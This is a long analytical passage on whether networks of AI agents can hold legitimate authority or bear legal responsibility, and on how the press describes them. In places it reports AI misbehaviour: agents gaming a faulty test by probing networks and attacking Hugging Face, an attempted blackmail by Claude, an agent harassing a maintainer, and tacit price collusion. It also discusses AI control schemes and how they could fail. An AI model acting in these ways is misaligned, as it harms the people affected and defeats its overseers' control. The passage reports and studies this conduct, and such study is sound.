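Baronchelli describes an experiment in which people had a similar problem. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell items for 69 of its employees. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet employees with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage and gave their deals nearly the same fairness ratings as the others did. So users' satisfaction with a network is poor evidence that it serves them well. A better test would be to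 compare farms that followed the network with similar farms that did not.

### Objections from consent, equality and appeal

Suppose Asha's father connected the farm to the network, and she inherited the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the consent theory, on which an authority is legitimate only if its subjects have consented to it. On this theory, the network has no authority over Asha, however good it is, because she never consented to it. The title of Himma's article makes a related complaint. A doctor may know better than her patient what he should eat, but this does not give her the right to order him to stop eating cheese.

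This objection is convincing when the decision affects only Asha. The network should not choose her fertiliser unless she wants it to. But her pumping affects 39 other farms, and if she could cancel the rota by withdrawing her consent, she could take the water the others were relying on. She may also owe her neighbours something without having agreed to it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared political obligations to those of friends and families, which people often have without choosing them. Such an obligation would give her a reason to keep to a fair rota, whether the neighbours or a network drew it up.

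The objection from democratic equality is harder to answer. In a bad week the network sends the water to the most valuable crops, so a few large growers get most of it and the small growers lose their harvest. Even if every forecast is correct, a small grower can complain that nobody asked her whether crop value should decide who gets water. On the democratic view, an assembly has legitimate authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal in making the law. The network can forecast well without treating the farmers as equals. Letting the AI agents vote would not help, because a large grower could run more of them.

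Raz can reply that moral reasons also count, so a small grower may have good reason to accept a fair rota even if she loses her harvest. But the farmers disagree about what is fair, and better soil data will not settle that. An assembly could decide who gets water first in a drought, while the network works out the daily schedule. The people in the village downstream would also need votes, since they use the river.

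Suppose one of Asha's sensors gets stuck on "wet", and the network gives her no water for three weeks. She needs someone who can check the sensor and overrule the network before her potatoes die. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* that AI agents increasingly work as both institutions and actors, and that we still lack the institutional mechanisms to assign responsibility for their collective decisions. The agents that refused Asha water, for example, might also handle her complaint.

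A farmer who complained to AI systems might not get a fair hearing. In a study by Laurito and colleagues, which Baronchelli cites, AI assistants choosing between comparable products or academic papers favoured descriptions written by language models more than human judges did. The study did not test complaints, but if the same preference applies to them, she would be at a disadvantage if she wrote in her own words. An appeal to a person would avoid this risk. Someone would also have to read the appeals, whereas no one read those that objectors sent in DeepMind's experiment.

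The lack of an appeal matters even to someone who accepts only Raz's account. If broken sensors go undetected because no one can appeal, the network will repeat the same mistakes and may end up right less often than Asha.

### An AI Leviathan

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that gain influence with little regard for people. Even if some developers build safe AIs, others may build selfish ones that outcompete them. He therefore proposes that cooperating AIs band together, with help from people, to stop any AI that tries to seize control. He calls this an "AI Leviathan", a collective of AIs and of humans who consent to be represented by it.

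Hendrycks's model is what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. In many species, the strongest male takes what he wants. Among capuchin monkeys, for example, he eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. People can unite against a bully, and weapons let even a weak person hurt a strong one. Hendrycks thinks this is why despotism is rarer and less stable among humans than among many other social animals.

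Hendrycks also describes how the plan could fail. It works only if no AI is stronger than all the rest combined, and power is often very unequal. If one AI had 55% of the computing power, the rest might be unable to stop it. AIs may also lack any equivalent of a weapon that makes the weak dangerous to the strong. The worst danger is that the cooperating AIs could unite against people. He accepts that a Leviathan would replace the risk from a single AI with risks from the whole system, but finds it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less dangerous than one powerful AI.

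To prevent collusion, Hendrycks wants the AIs to depend on people. He compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90% of the organic material they produce. But people would have little to offer advanced AIs, so developers would have to build in the dependence, for example by making AIs that cannot work properly unless people are doing well. Hendrycks expects that evolutionary pressure might eventually produce AIs that escape this dependence.

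Experiments since 2023 give reasons for both hope and worry. When some of DeepMind's agents cheated, others objected, though no one had told them to police the group. Hendrycks's plan would give such objectors the power to stop it. But the OpenAI agents cooperated in a real attack. If a Leviathan's members were mostly copies of one model, as in both of these groups, it could itself be the dominant AI it was supposed to prevent.

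It is also unclear where this Leviathan's authority would come from. Hendrycks says its members would delegate their power in exchange for protection and order, which resembles Hobbes's account. But he advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades. AIs without rights could contribute power, but on Hobbes's account they would have no authority to give. The authority would have to come from the people who consented, and they could not consent for everyone else. Without a government behind it, the AI Leviathan would be more like a private security force than a state.

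### Several rulers or divided powers

Baronchelli expects something less unified than a Leviathan, in which a few platforms each govern their own agents tightly but nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Suppose one platform's agent sells a machine to a buyer whose agent belongs to another platform, and the machine arrives broken. The first platform's rules make the buyer pay for the return, and the second platform's rules make the seller pay. Neither platform has authority over the other. Hobbes thought kingdoms were in a similar position, since they have no common power above them and invade one another out of fear.

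Baronchelli draws on work by researchers at Google DeepMind, who use the term *sandbox economy* for the layer of digital markets forming as AI agents trade with one another. They warn that, on the present course, it will emerge by accident and spill over into the rest of the economy. If people designed such a market deliberately, they could agree on its rules before firms came to depend on it, though they would still have to decide who writes those rules.

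Markets already have terms that nobody wrote. Calvano and colleagues found that simple algorithms in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. A customer who overpaid in such a market could not point to an agreement between the firms, because there was none.

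Baronchelli thinks markets also suggest a remedy, which is to give different powers to different institutions. In a stock market, for example, the exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate, and a court can order a firm to pay compensation. Many countries have divided sovereign power between governments, legislatures and courts for centuries without the civil war that Hobbes thought this would cause. People who lose a dispute with one of these bodies can often take it to another.

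Baronchelli thinks the important question is whether someone harmed by what many agents did together can reach a person with the authority to put it right. This is a good test, but it works only if the victim knows about the harm. The Anthropic employees who had the weaker model would have had no reason to complain. A regulator could help by running the same sale with different agents and publishing the difference in price. Some harms would also happen too fast for anyone to complain in time. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An institution that oversees AI agents would therefore need the power to stop trading before hearing arguments.

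The proposals differ in what they could provide.

| | Consent | Competence | A way to contest decisions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's AI Leviathan | From the people who join it, but not from others it affects | Plausible for stopping a dangerous AI, but untested | None described | Yes, unless one AI is stronger than the rest combined |
| Several platform rulers | From users, if they have a real alternative | Probably good on each platform's own business | Only if the platform allows it | On each platform, but not between them |
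| Divided powers | Through elected governments, where these set up the institutions | Depends on each institution's staff and tools | Yes, if victims can detect the harm | Yes, but institutions may be slow or disagree |

Divided powers offer the best case for legitimate authority, because someone outside the network can correct it. They are least effective at stopping a powerful AI that ignores courts and regulators, which is the main strength of Hendrycks's proposal. The two approaches could be combined if a public body commissioned AI agents to watch for dangerous systems and cut off their access to computers. In Hobbes's terms, the agents would be actors and the public body would be their author. The public body could limit what the agents did and would have to answer to anyone they shut down by mistake. The arrangement would still depend on people being able to switch off the agents,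 the difficulty Hendrycks raised about his own plan.

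## Should the law hold such a collective responsible?

Three firms handle a grower's cut flowers on their way to market, and each uses an AI agent. The cold store's agent saves electricity by turning the cooling down when a collection is less than six hours away. The haulier's agent offers discounts for later collections if waiting would let it fill a lorry. The wholesaler's agent, which books the transport, accepts any discounted delay of less than six hours. One weekend the haulier's agent delays the same collection six times, each time at the last minute and by five hours. Because the collection is always less than six hours away, the cooling stays down for a day and a half, and £90,000 worth of flowers wilt.

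None of the firms ordered this. Each had tested its agent with the other two for weeks, and no collection had moved more than once. The wholesaler pays only for flowers that arrive, so the grower bears the loss, and she has no contract with the store or the haulier.

### Who could the grower sue?

The *users* are the employees who gave the agents their instructions. The haulier's dispatcher allowed delays because hauliers often have to make them. Negligence generally means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and she had no reason to foresee this one.

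The three firms are the *deployers*. An employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, and *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) quotes a reviewer who suggests extending this rule to AI. A firm would pay if its agent acted unreasonably while serving the firm's purposes, whether or not the agent could understand moral reasons. That would cover an agent that switched off the cooling for no reason. But all three firms' agents acted sensibly on what they knew. The haulier's agent, for example, took the flowers to be in a working cold store, where even six delays would not harm them.

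The developer built the model that all three agents run on. Many legal systems make manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of negligence, but it is hard to call an agent defective for following sensible instructions.

So the grower may recover nothing. If one person had run the store, the lorries and the orders, and had left her flowers in a warm room for a day and a half, she could have sued him. This looks like a *responsibility gap*, a harm that is more than a mere accident but for which we cannot fairly hold any individual responsible. The gap would probably narrow after the first case, because firms that let this happen again could have foreseen it.

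List uses a stricter definition, adapted from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which requires the harm to be something that at least a minimal agent did. The three AI agents share no goal or way of deciding, so together they are probably not an agent, and none of them spoiled the flowers alone. On this definition, the loss may be closer to an avalanche, which Franklin and Rachman's interview with List gives as an example of harm that is nobody's fault. The grower has still lost £90,000, and the law can decide who should pay her without first settling whether a collective agent existed.

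Gaps like this are also rarer than talk of "rogue collectives" suggests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so there was an obvious company to sue.

### List's proposal

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody as responsible as the harm seemed to warrant. List takes this as a reason to hold companies responsible as well as the people in them. British law moved in that direction with a 2007 Act, under which a company can be guilty of manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of a gross failure of care.

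List argues that people are responsible for what a group does only if they carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. Their shares of responsibility may not add up to what one person would bear for the same act. He thinks the same is true of the people who operate, own and design an AI system. He doesn't accept that unpredictability automatically excuses a system's makers, but the system could still do harm even if they took every reasonable precaution.

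A gap in responsibility does not justify blaming whatever caused the harm. Hurricanes cause harm, for example, but people don't hold them responsible. On List's account, an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can make judgments about right and wrong and act on them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choices. Many companies can meet these conditions, since they have ethics committees and compliance departments and can respond to criticism with reasons.

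List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes uses, such as medicine and war, only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it. Money or insurance might have to back the arrangement so that victims could collect compensation.

He describes two ways to build a system that meets the first condition. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which makes the system easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write morality down completely. Or they could train it on many examples of good decisions, which may bring it closer to human judgment but makes it harder to verify. He also supports requiring an "ethical black box", a recorder like those on aircraft. Recorders on the three agents would let an investigator reconstruct all six delays, but would not settle who should pay.

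### A reply to List

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper in the same journal, rejects both conditions. It calls the first too demanding. Doctors injure and misdiagnose many patients, and an AI system that did better would be worth having even if it understood nothing about morality. Regulators could monitor it and take it off the market if it became dangerous.

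The comment objects that the second condition is unfair. A responsibility gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, so making someone accept full liability assigns them more responsibility than they have. A company at least has members and directors who agreed to take on a role. But a developer may lose contact with a system that keeps learning after it is sold, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. The comment argues that if a company does agree to be liable, its liability comes from ordinary principles about companies, and the AI adds nothing new. The comment prefers no-fault insurance, at least for medical AI, because it would compensate patients without holding anyone liable for harm that was not their fault.

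The comment is right about the first condition, but this does little to weaken List's position, because only one of his conditions has to be met. A hospital could therefore use an amoral diagnostic system as long as someone accepted liability for it.

The fairness objection is weaker because liability need not imply blame. An employer pays for a careless driver's accident even if it chose and trained the driver well, partly because it profits from the driver's work. Many countries also impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on the operators of nuclear power stations, usually with a cap and compulsory insurance. This counts against the comment's doubt that the law already imposes such liability for harms on the scale of a mistaken military strike. The comment's own no-fault scheme would also need funding. If AI companies paid the premiums, the result would be quite close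 to what List wants, with the cost spread more widely.

Still, the comment identifies a weakness in List's second condition, which does not say who should accept liability. In the flower case, even if each firm accepted liability for everything its own agent did wrong, the grower would get nothing, because no single agent did anything wrong. The three firms would need a rule about harm that their agents cause together.

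### Persons, agents and moral status

A *legal person* is anything that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It need not be an agent or have *moral status*, which means mattering for its own sake.

| | Is it an agent? | Is it a legal person? | Does it have moral status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that exists only on paper | No | Yes | No |
| The Whanganui River in New Zealand | No | Yes, since 2017 | Disputed |
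| The film club's committee | Yes | Not unless the club incorporates | No, though its members do |
| A chimpanzee | Yes | Not in most countries | Probably |
| An AI agent | Yes, in the behavioural sense | No | On List's view, only if it could be conscious |

Legal personhood therefore neither follows from collective agency nor proves it. Lawmakers can decide on personhood by asking what it would achieve. List gives the example of a university, which needs the rights to own buildings and employ staff in order to teach. He calls such rights *derivative*, because they serve the interests of others. He would give AI systems legal personhood only if this benefited those who matter for their own sake, people above all. In the flower case, legal personhood would help the grower only if the new legal person had money.

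In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for the damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers wanted this to escape responsibility. List replies that making companies legal persons has not absolved their directors and managers. This is true of harm that directors personally cause, but limited liability exists to protect shareholders from a company's debts, and the owners of an electronic person would probably want the same protection.

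List thinks an entity would need consciousness, or at least the potential for it, to have the stronger rights that people have for their own sake. Consciousness here means that there is something it is like to be that entity. He does not require consciousness for responsibility, so an entity could be to blame for what it did and still not matter for its own sake.

List doubts that companies or the AI systems of 2021 were conscious, because they lacked the dense internal feedback found in mammal brains. He relies on integrated information theory, which many neuroscientists dispute. His argument concerns how a system processes information, so the much greater abilities of today's models do not by themselves refute it. A network of agents that exchange occasional messages looks even less like a brain than a single model does.

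### Can software already control a company?

In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that software could gain many of the powers of a legal person without any new law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of company. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. She writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, requiring the company to do whatever a certain program decides. Then she resigns. The company still exists without members and can own property and make contracts. Its rules require it to follow the program, so the program controls a legal person without being one itself.

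Under model legislation that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. If a court disagreed, a founder might instead set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that legislatures wrote these laws for companies with members, and that the laws do not contain the loophole Bayern sees. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, thought the method could work and was alarmed by it. Criminals could use such companies, and states that compete for company registrations would have little reason to stop them. No court seems to have ruled on the question. Scherer is probably right that judges would resist, but a company could do a lot of business before a case reached them.

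Bayern's argument is about control and does not depend on the program being an agent. The founder could write an operating agreement that followed a list of random numbers, and the company would still be a legal person.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina has made the most ambitious proposal. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government completed a draft companies law, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026). Article 14 creates the "automated company", which does its business through AI agents or other autonomous software and needs no employees for ordinary operations. Its name must include "Automatizada", and it is liable with its own assets for damage its AI agents cause.

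Article 1 of the draft requires at least one person to form a company, although another company counts as a person. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, the bill also requires a human administrator, who may use AI to make decisions but must supervise the results. The draft is therefore less radical than press coverage, which described companies without people. In elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*, an official gives the example of a program that writes news articles and that a newspaper could hire as a company. Under the draft, the company would be the legal person, and the AI agents would be its equipment, not its members.

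In La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*, the ministry behind the bill argues that an AI agent can take real risks only within a structure that has its own assets and limited liability. Victims may object to the limited liability. Suppose the members put $10,000 into an automated company, and its agents cause $1 million of damage. The victims can take whatever the company owns, but article 18 limits the members' losses to what they agreed to contribute. Article 3 lets a court make members or controllers pay if someone used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of intent. But courts are supposed to use this power sparingly, and they might not use it when an honest company had too little money.

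In an openly hostile El Destape article, *Empresas sin empleados, dueños invisibles y justicia offshore*, the lawyer Pablo Serdán complains that the bill treats AI agents as human enough to be liable for damage, yet still lets the people behind them keep the profit as if the agents were things. Shareholders in any limited company can similarly keep its profits and leave its debts unpaid. But an ordinary company usually has employees and managers who might notice a problem, and whom a victim could sue if they were negligent, while an automated company might have only its administrator. According to the article, the government also left out an emergency off switch proposed by the entrepreneur Emiliano Kargieman, whose academic work is the basis for the bill.

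In August the government promised changes. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the new text would require a responsible natural or legal person, and concludes that this rules out a company with no human participation. The requirement alone may not do so, because if the responsible person can be another company, the victim may have to go through several companies to find a human being. A separate bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, addresses this problem more directly by combining automated companies with identification of their real owners.

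The government's bill was still in committee in late September, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. It does not seem to have been voted on at the Senate's last ordinary session in November, which was dominated by electoral reform and a gambling law, according to Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying*.

### American and European law

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. These laws stop courts from treating an AI system as a person, but they do not clearly stop an AI system from running a company, which is already a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors and managers.

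The European Union has extended the liability of manufacturers rather than create electronic persons. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them.

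Even so, the directive would not help the grower. It does not cover property used only for work, and the developer of her agents could still argue that its product was not defective. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. The grower would therefore have to rely on her country's ordinary negligence law.

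### What could a sanction do?

A fine gives a company a reason to change its procedures. An open network has no assets, so a fine would fall on the agents' owners, and a court would need a reason to think they should pay.

A threat also works only on something that expects to be around later and cares what happens to it. A threat of shutdown would have had little effect on the OpenAI agents that volunteered for experiments that could end their runs.

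Shutting agents down can still prevent further harm, as when OpenAI deactivated its main model after the attack. This is more like recalling a dangerous product than punishing an offender. It also affects agents that did nothing wrong. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board did not join the attack. In an open network, shutting down every agent would cut off people who relied on agents like those 500.

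A network's membership may also change before a court can penalize it. Suppose a network of 300 agents causes a loss in March, and a court reaches a verdict two years later. By then half the agents may have left and 1,000 others may have joined. A penalty on the network would fall mostly on newcomers, while many of those that caused the loss would escape. A company's new shareholders also bear the cost of old wrongs, but they should have been able to learn of the risk from the company's accounts before buying.

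If a network had its own money, a settled way of making decisions and someone to represent it in court, these problems would mostly disappear. It could then register as a company, and existing law would apply to it. Until then, if the law held the network responsible, victims would be suing a defendant that could not pay them.

### Owners and insurance

Making the owners liable together would work better. The law could require every AI agent that does business to have a registered owner, as most countries do with cars. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor, told CNA that Argentina's bill could partly achieve this by giving AI agents a digital ID. The law could also make owners *jointly liable*, without proof of fault, for losses their agents caused together. The grower could then claim the whole £90,000 from any of the three firms, and the firms would divide the cost among themselves. If they shared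 it equally, each would pay £30,000. If the haulier went bankrupt, the other two would pay £45,000 each.

Such a rule could be unfair to a firm whose agent played a tiny part. A court could let that firm recover most of what it paid from the others, but the firm would still bear the risk that they could not pay. The rule would also give firms a reason to check which other agents their own agents dealt with. None of the existing forms of liability gave the cold store that reason.

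A registered owner may have no more money than Argentina's $10,000 company, so the law would also need to make owners buy insurance. If the chance of losing a £90,000 shipment this way were one in 1,000 each year, the average cost would be only £90 a year. Insurers could charge more for agents that lack recorders or limits on repeated delays, which would encourage firms to add them.

Insurance works best when losses happen independently. If thousands of agents run on one model, an update could make many of them fail on the same weekend. A thousand losses like the grower's would cost £90 million at once, and an insurer that had collected £90 for each could not pay. Governments might have to cap claims or cover what insurers can't pay, as many do for nuclear accidents.

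Some agents would still have no traceable owner, for example because someone had downloaded a model and was running it anonymously. Cars present the same problem, and in Britain a body funded by motor insurers compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the grower even if nobody found out whose agents had left her flowers in the warm.

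## When is it useful or harmful to describe a network as an agent?

The grower whose flowers wilted might tell her neighbours that "the network kept putting off my collection". Taken literally, this is probably false, because the three firms' AI agents had no shared goal and no way to make decisions together. It would still be a useful warning, because a neighbour might then insist on a fixed collection time. In court it could do harm, because the judge might overlook the firms that had set the agents' limits.

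### When the description is useful

Describing a network as an agent is useful if it helps someone predict or change what the network does better than an account of its members would, given a reasonable amount of effort. Accounting for the members can take a great deal of work. Adevărul's *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni* (2026), a Romanian news article, reports that OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours. Someone who read one message a second without sleeping would need 31 days to read them all. A manager who has to decide tomorrow whether to give such a group more computing power will have to treat it as a unit of some kind.

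Whether it is useful to describe a network as an agent also depends on the purpose. A security team that has closed one way into its servers can usefully think of 700 attacking agents as a single attacker that will look for another way in. If the team wants to find an agent that might report the attack, it needs to consider the agents individually, because some had doubts and others did not.

A description of a network's members can also be wrong. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport tried to make the word "swarm" less frightening by explaining that an AI agent is a program running in a loop. The program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and adds the result to the next prompt. The prompts eventually grow too long for the model to handle well, so the program passes single steps to new loops with fresh prompts. On his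 account, a swarm is one main loop with helpers, and stopping the main loop would stop them all.

Coding tools often run agents from one main loop, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not work this way. On 1 September, Newport corrected his first account, saying that OpenAI seemed to have run many hundreds of independent loops. A security team that relied on the first account would have looked for a main loop to stop when there was none.

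One of Newport's readers defended describing the agents as having beliefs and goals. The reader argued that the agents would not have done many of the things they did if they had not believed that the test would check how they got their answers. This is a useful prediction, and it suggests what OpenAI could change. But the reader attributes the belief to each agent, so the argument gives no reason to attribute one to the group.

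A false description can still be useful. Ivy doesn't look for anything, but a gardener who says it is looking for a way into the house will probably cut it back from the window before it gets in.

### How the description does harm

Describing a group as an agent can do harm even when the description is true, because it can hide who made the decision. Suppose a film club's committee buys a projector, and the treasurer chooses the supplier, who is her brother. A member who hears only that "the committee" bought it will not know whom to ask about the price.

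Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, by a bioethicist, calls it "responsibility laundering" when people excuse themselves by saying that an AI acted on its own. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a programming library, rejected some code from an AI agent. The agent then researched him and published an attack on him. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh, anonymously, that it had acted on its own with little oversight. That may well be true, but this person had started the agent and left it unsupervised. The same excuse would be more convincing if there were a thousand agents, because it is easier to believe that nobody could have controlled them.

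Describing a network as a collective can also lead people to obey it when nobody has earned that obedience. Researchers have warned, according to City St George's, that fleets of AI personas could infiltrate online groups and create the appearance of public agreement. If one campaigner ran 500 such accounts, a newcomer who believed that "the community has decided" might unknowingly defer to that one person.

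AI agents may be open to the same influence. During the July attack, one agent apparently paused after realising what it was taking part in. It rejoined when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, because it took the message as authorisation. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi explain this as a change of role. Language models learn from stories of every kind and work partly by acting out a character, so a new message can change which story they act out. When a version of Claude tried to blackmail people, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

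If Farrell and Shalizi are right, descriptions of AI networks, unlike descriptions of ivy, can influence how later versions of the thing described behave. News stories about a hive mind whose members die for the cause may become training data for later agents, which could then imitate those members. Anthropic's finding concerned a single model's behaviour, however, so it is only a guess that stories about collectives would work in the same way.

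A bad comparison can also misdirect safeguards. Krueger, the safety researcher who compared swarms to bees, also asked CBS News readers to imagine prisoners whose handcuffs had been removed. Prisoners already want to get out, so the obvious remedy is to put the handcuffs back on. But OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to pass a test, so giving them a test they could pass would have helped, as would stronger barriers.

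### How the press turned many agents into one

On 26 August, the independent investigators published their report on the attack. Grinbaum records that Reuters wrote that day about "rogue" agents in a coordinated "swarm". A day later, The Decoder described a "rogue AI collective" that recruited members and sacrificed them. By 29 August, Gizmodo was describing a "hierarchical quasi-government" and a hive mind.

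Grinbaum lists the substitutions that produced this story: temporary coordinators became leaders, costly experiments became sacrifices, and the agents' many separate reasons became a common cause. Readers could then imagine a single character that wanted, decided and hid things. Some of these substitutions also change what readers should expect to find. An attack with leaders should collapse without them, and agents with a common cause should mention it when they explain why they joined. Only about a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample did mention one.

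A podcast quoted by Newport went further than the newspapers, describing three successive "secret AI civilizations" and a "conspiracy". Social Europe calls the word "civilisation" excessive, but warns that anyone who dismisses it too quickly may miss that agents can now organise themselves in ways nobody would discover by inspecting one of them. Baronchelli, in *AI: the swarm is here*, describes this change without personifying the network. He says that the agents coordinated without anything waking up. They needed no commander who understood the whole operation, because the message board let useful discoveries last and spread.

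Plain language is hard to keep up, though. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns observers not to anthropomorphise the swarm too much, but then discusses "kamikaze watchers", agents that set tripwires to observe a supposed grader even though this could end their own runs.

### The Hermon moment

Grinbaum does not think the reporters simply made a mistake. Nobody can read all the agents' messages and transcripts, so anyone who wants to understand what happened needs a shorter story, with a beginning and some turning points. He is interested in how the beginning shapes the rest of the story.

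The Book of the Watchers, an ancient Jewish text, tells how two hundred angels plan to go down to Earth and take human wives. Their leader, Shemihazah, fears that the others will back out and leave him to take the punishment alone. So they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon that binds them to carry out the plan together. Grinbaum uses the term *Hermon moment* for retelling a gradual process as if it had started with a single founding act like this one.

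The records contain no message proposing that the OpenAI agents become a group. The first message on their main board was one agent's request for help. A less popular board already existed, and conventions such as HOLD came later. A film about the incident would probably still open with that first message and present it as the moment the collective began.

The film would then start when the agents find one another, too late to show what people did earlier. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), a Hungarian account of the incident, begins with those actions. Between 30% and 40% of the test's tasks were faulty, for example because a necessary file was missing. OpenAI had also trained its models never to give up and rewarded them only for success. On 27 June, a security system alerted engineers to unusual probing of the company's internal network. They could see that the traffic came from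 the tests, and they let the tests continue. OpenAI could have acted differently at each of these points.

Grinbaum worries that the phrase "rogue AI collective" draws scrutiny away from the people behind the agents. He argues that those who design and deploy AI systems must account for their choices even when the agents together do something no designer intended. He adds that anyone who proposes another such experiment owes an explanation to the people it could affect.

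The worry is reasonable, but Grinbaum offers no evidence about how readers reacted. Newport read the same dramatic accounts and blamed OpenAI, which he wants regulators to hold strictly liable. Researchers could test the claim by giving two groups of readers articles with the same facts, one about "a rogue collective" and the other about "agents that OpenAI was testing", then asking both groups who should pay for the damage.

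Describing a network as an agent need not excuse the individuals in it or behind it. In the Book of the Watchers, God punishes all the angels who swore the oath but still specifies which angel did what. A newspaper could likewise report what the AI agents did together and, in the same paragraph, who ran them.

### Rival pictures and what each recommends

Suppose AI agents book scanner appointments for a hospital's wards. The agents have started swapping appointments with one another, and the ward for elderly patients keeps getting the 3 a.m. slots. A manager's response will depend on how she thinks of the network. If she thinks of it as a single mind, she will try to find out what it wants and may switch it off.

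In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow like a city, through billions of people and AI agents interacting. They think fear of a single giant mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They want people to put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. A courtroom works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. One branch of government could use an AI system to check another branch's AI system. On this view, the hospital manager should appoint an auditor with the power to cancel unfair swaps.

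One problem is that the auditor might be a copy of the agents it audits. A court would be of little use if the judge and both attorneys always thought alike. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family. A city can also contain collective agents. Evans and his co-authors say that a corporation or state acts with collective agency, so their account does not settle whether any particular group in the city is an agent.

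Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compared large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use what many others know. If the hospital manager saw the network this way, she would ask which wards gain from the swaps and what information the swaps leave out. Perhaps the agents record how urgent each scan is, but not how badly a confused patient copes with being woken at night.

This comparison does not settle the question of agency, because bureaucracies are agents and markets are not. A tax office has procedures and policies and may reply to a complaint, but a market cannot receive one. Farrell and Shalizi now call AI agents "animated storybooks", collections of written knowledge that can act on the world. In a note on the essay, *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell still denies that AI is an individual intelligence in the making. But a system that can break into a server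 is an agent in the behavioural sense. On the storybook view, asking a model to play a hacker is risky if other hackers have a channel through which they can prompt it.

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Michael Morris (2026) argues that the OpenAI agents were a tribe, not a swarm. Birds in a flock only respond to their neighbours, so a few compromised members can lead the rest astray. Members of a tribe also imitate one another's habits, admire those with prestige and preserve traditions. Morris finds all three behaviours among the OpenAI agents, citing their shared commands, sacrifices for the group and identity badges.

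The difference between a swarm and a tribe matters for safeguards. Against a swarm, a security team might plant a few decoys. A group that checks identities could detect them, so the team would do better to find out what newcomers learn and where they learn it. Morris goes too far when he says that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, because their written reasoning can't show that. "Tribe" also suggests one people with one culture, but in the SwarmWorld simulation, at least, the agents were more divided. In *SwarmWorld*, Downes (2026) cites the finding that they formed lasting neighbourhoods, with a few local hubs and some agents that linked one neighbourhood to another, rather than moving in step as one group or working separately.

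In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Harry Law and Ben Bariach (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and come home with fish. The next time, fewer captains may turn back. Well-behaved agents could likewise lose out to a few that ignore the rules, so Law and Bariach want people to work as hard on the conditions and incentives around agents as on the agents themselves.

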